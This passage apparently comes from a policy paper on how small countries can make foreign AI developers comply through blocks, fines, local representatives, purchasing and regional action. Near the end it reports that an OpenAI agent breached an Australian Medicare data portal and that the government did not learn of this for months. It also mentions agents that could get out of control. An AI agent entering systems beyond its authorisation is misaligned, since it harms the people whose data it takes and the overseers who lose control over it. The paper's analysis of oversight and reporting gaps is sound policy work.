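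The effect of the two blocks is unclear. X announced on 14 January that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then, Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general had both opened investigations. In *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*, Ang (2026) reports experts' view that government action was probably inevitable given how easily people could make the images. The blocks were the fastest penalty and probably added to the pressure, but xAI might well have made the same changes without them.

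The blocks were also easy to get around. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another country, where no block applies, and takes minutes to install. Users can reach Grok through X too, and an internet provider that blocks Grok's website can't easily pick out Grok's replies in X's encrypted traffic.

A block that people can get around with a VPN can still hurt a company, because most people won't bother and the company loses their business. It protects victims less well, because anyone who has a VPN or lives in a country with no block can still make a fake picture of a student and send it to the whole school.

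Indonesia and Malaysia acted after the harm had become public. Much AI law elsewhere has the same limitation. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied address uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities.

Governments can also abuse the power to block. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021, after the company deleted a post by the president, and a West African regional court later ruled the ban unlawful. A blocking law should name the harms that justify a block, and each block should expire within a few weeks unless a judge extends it.

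### When a company has reason to comply

A simple condition helps to explain why fines and blocks work in some countries and not in others. A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule, instead of ignoring it, when

C < p × F + q × V

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the chance of punishment and F is the fine. The chance that the country shuts the company out is q, and V is the profit the company would then lose.

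Kenya's shelved bill would have capped the fine for an offence at five million shillings, about $39,000. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, which is about $39,000 every 18 seconds. Nigeria's $220 million fine on Meta was roughly half a day of the company's worldwide revenue in 2024.

Oraro called the bill's punishments "sufficient for deterrent purposes". They would deter an eight-person company in Nairobi, which could go bankrupt, but not a foreign developer, even if a Kenyan court could convict one. The administrative fines, which the bill left to later regulations, could have been higher.

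The table applies the condition to three cases with invented costs, profits and chances. The fine (F) is Kenya's maximum and the chance of punishment (p) is one half, so p × F is about $19,000.

| What the country asks for | Cost of complying (C) | Yearly profit there (V) | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full assessment, in a medium-sized market | $500,000 | $5 million | Complies if the chance of exclusion is above about 10 percent |
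| A full assessment, in a small market | $500,000 | $200,000 | Ignores the rule, or leaves |
| Copies of documents already filed in Europe, in a small market | $15,000 | $200,000 | Complies |

In the medium-sized market, the fine makes almost no difference. The company complies because it might otherwise lose $5 million a year, so the government's threat of a block has to be credible.

A bigger fine wouldn't help in the small market either, because the company could leave. With an even chance of a $2 million fine, ignoring the rule would cost the company $1 million on average and complying would cost $500,000, but leaving would cost only $200,000. However large the fine, a country can't make a company spend more on compliance than the market is worth, unless the company has property there or owes a penalty for something it has already done. If the company left, people who used the model would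 lose it or reach it through a VPN with no local protection.

The last row gives more reason for hope. A small country does best to ask for things that a developer already has, because providing them costs almost nothing extra. The FCCPC's comparison with Europe was effective partly because Meta could hardly claim that a policy it already applied to Germans was impossible. A ministry could ask for the safety report that the developer sent to Brussels, a contact who answers within a day, and the same warnings that European customers receive.

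The condition leaves out some things that companies care about. A developer may refuse a request that would cost little to meet in Malawi because it expects fifty other governments to make the same request, which would raise the total cost. Bad publicity makes a developer more likely to comply, and xAI had a great deal of it in January 2026. Revenue also overstates what a company would lose by leaving. Anthropic had an operating loss in the same quarter, and a developer short of computing power could serve other customers with the capacity it had been using for Malawi.

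### Local representatives, public purchasing and regional action

A foreign company is more likely to be punished if it has a local representative. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies to appoint one, and Vietnam requires a local contact for high-risk systems. The regulator can send legal papers to the representative, which can save months of argument about whether the company received them. The company still might not pay, because its representative may be only a law firm that accepts its mail.

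A bond would help more. If a country has a one-in-ten chance of collecting a $500,000 fine from a company with no local assets, the fine's expected value is $50,000. If the company must first leave $500,000 in a local bank, the chance of collecting might rise to nine in ten and the expected value to $450,000. But the bond also adds to the cost of entering the market, and many companies wouldn't enter for a few thousand users. South Korea's revenue and user thresholds avoid this problem. The law should also protect the representative from prison for the company's decisions, or few people will take the job.

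Public purchasing works even in very small markets, because the government can exclude a supplier on its own. If a health ministry spends $400,000 a year on an AI system and asks the supplier for $30,000 worth of tests, the supplier will probably agree. If it doesn't, the ministry can buy from somebody else, without a tribunal or a five-year appeal. The contract could also let the ministry fine the supplier for each late incident report by deducting the fine from the next payment.

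Purchasing conditions work only if the ministry can buy from someone else. If only two companies make models that handle Chichewa well, and both refuse the conditions, the ministry has to drop them or go without the service. Purchasing rules also don't stop a doctor from pasting patient notes into a free chatbot on a personal phone. To prevent that, a ministry needs a rule for its own staff and a tool good enough that they don't want to break the rule.

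Acting with neighbours increases V, the market's value to the company. Seven small markets worth $200,000 each are worth $1.4 million together, which is more than the $500,000 cost of one full assessment. This requires the seven governments to accept the same assessment. If each insists on its own, the cost rises to $3.5 million and the company leaves all seven. Each government could still add a small local test. At $50,000 per country, these tests would bring the total cost to $850,000, still well below $1.4 million.

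Keeping a joint block in place is harder than starting one. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within a day of each other but restored access separately. A developer could persuade one government to drop out by offering it a training centre or free access for schools. Governments could make such deals less attractive by agreeing that none of them will lift a block until a joint team has repeated the test that led to it.

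For most small countries, purchasing is the best place to start, because they can use it now. Representatives make sense once a provider has enough users in the country to want to stay. Regional action has the most potential against large developers, but it requires governments to give up some freedom to make their own deals.

### Models and agents beyond the reach of a market

All these measures depend on the company wanting something from the country. A developer that gives away an open-weight model earns nothing when somebody in Dar es Salaam downloads it, and there is no account to close, so both V and the chance of punishment may be close to zero. Blocking Grok did not stop people from using free image models to make the same pictures on a home computer.

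The country still has authority over people who use the model within its borders. It can prosecute the fraudster and forbid banks from using a model with a known defect. It can also protect likely victims directly, for example by having mobile-money companies hold unusually large transfers for an hour and call the customer. This stops some frauds regardless of which model wrote the message.

Models that a developer uses only internally are even harder for foreign governments to regulate. Developers use these models to write code and run research, and one could cause harm abroad if somebody stole it or if its agents got out of control. Malawi, for example, can't ban sales of a model that isn't sold there. In theory its government could threaten to restrict the company's other products, but it wouldn't know that anything had happened. Only the developer's home government is well placed to inspect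 these models.

An AI agent can also act inside a country from abroad. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

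Blocking a chatbot keeps people in the country from using the model, but the model's agents can still reach computers there. Australia, a rich country with its own AI safety institute, still waited about three months for the news. A small health ministry with no security team might never have heard. Criminal law may not help much, because computer-crime offences generally require intent, and a developer can truthfully say it never meant its agent to break in.

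#### Who has to report an incident

A duty to report would have given Australia a stronger claim to early notice. But Schwab and colleagues found that existing reporting duties rely on channels created under older rules, so a bank may have to report an outage even though the developer of the model it uses does not have to report anything.

Reporting thresholds are a further difficulty. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of the rules in California and the EU, in which Gomez and colleagues found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in their own sample. If an agent took 200 records from one clinic in each of ten countries, and every country required a report only above 1,000 records, nobody would have to report the loss of 2,000. The Medicare breach had minor direct effects,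 so it could fall below many such thresholds, even though it revealed something important about what the agent would do.

A small country would also struggle to punish a developer for hiding a breach. Suppose admitting the breach would cost the developer $5 million in lost business, and there is a 20 percent chance of it coming out anyway. If it did come out, the developer would lose the $5 million and also owe the penalty, so the penalty would have to exceed $20 million before disclosure became the less expensive choice on average. Few small states could collect that much, but the developer's home government could. A law there requiring prompt notice to every affected country would help Malawi more than any law Malawi could pass.

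In the meantime, a government can improve its own chances of noticing incidents. It can require hospitals and ministries to keep access logs for a year and report any intrusion to one office, whether or not they know that AI was involved. It can also publish an address for incident notices and have staff check it even at weekends, so that a developer can't blame a three-month delay in reporting on having no one to contact.

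A government that buys a released model can also write the contract's incident clause to cover any case in which the developer's systems, including unreleased models and agents, interacted with the country's computers.
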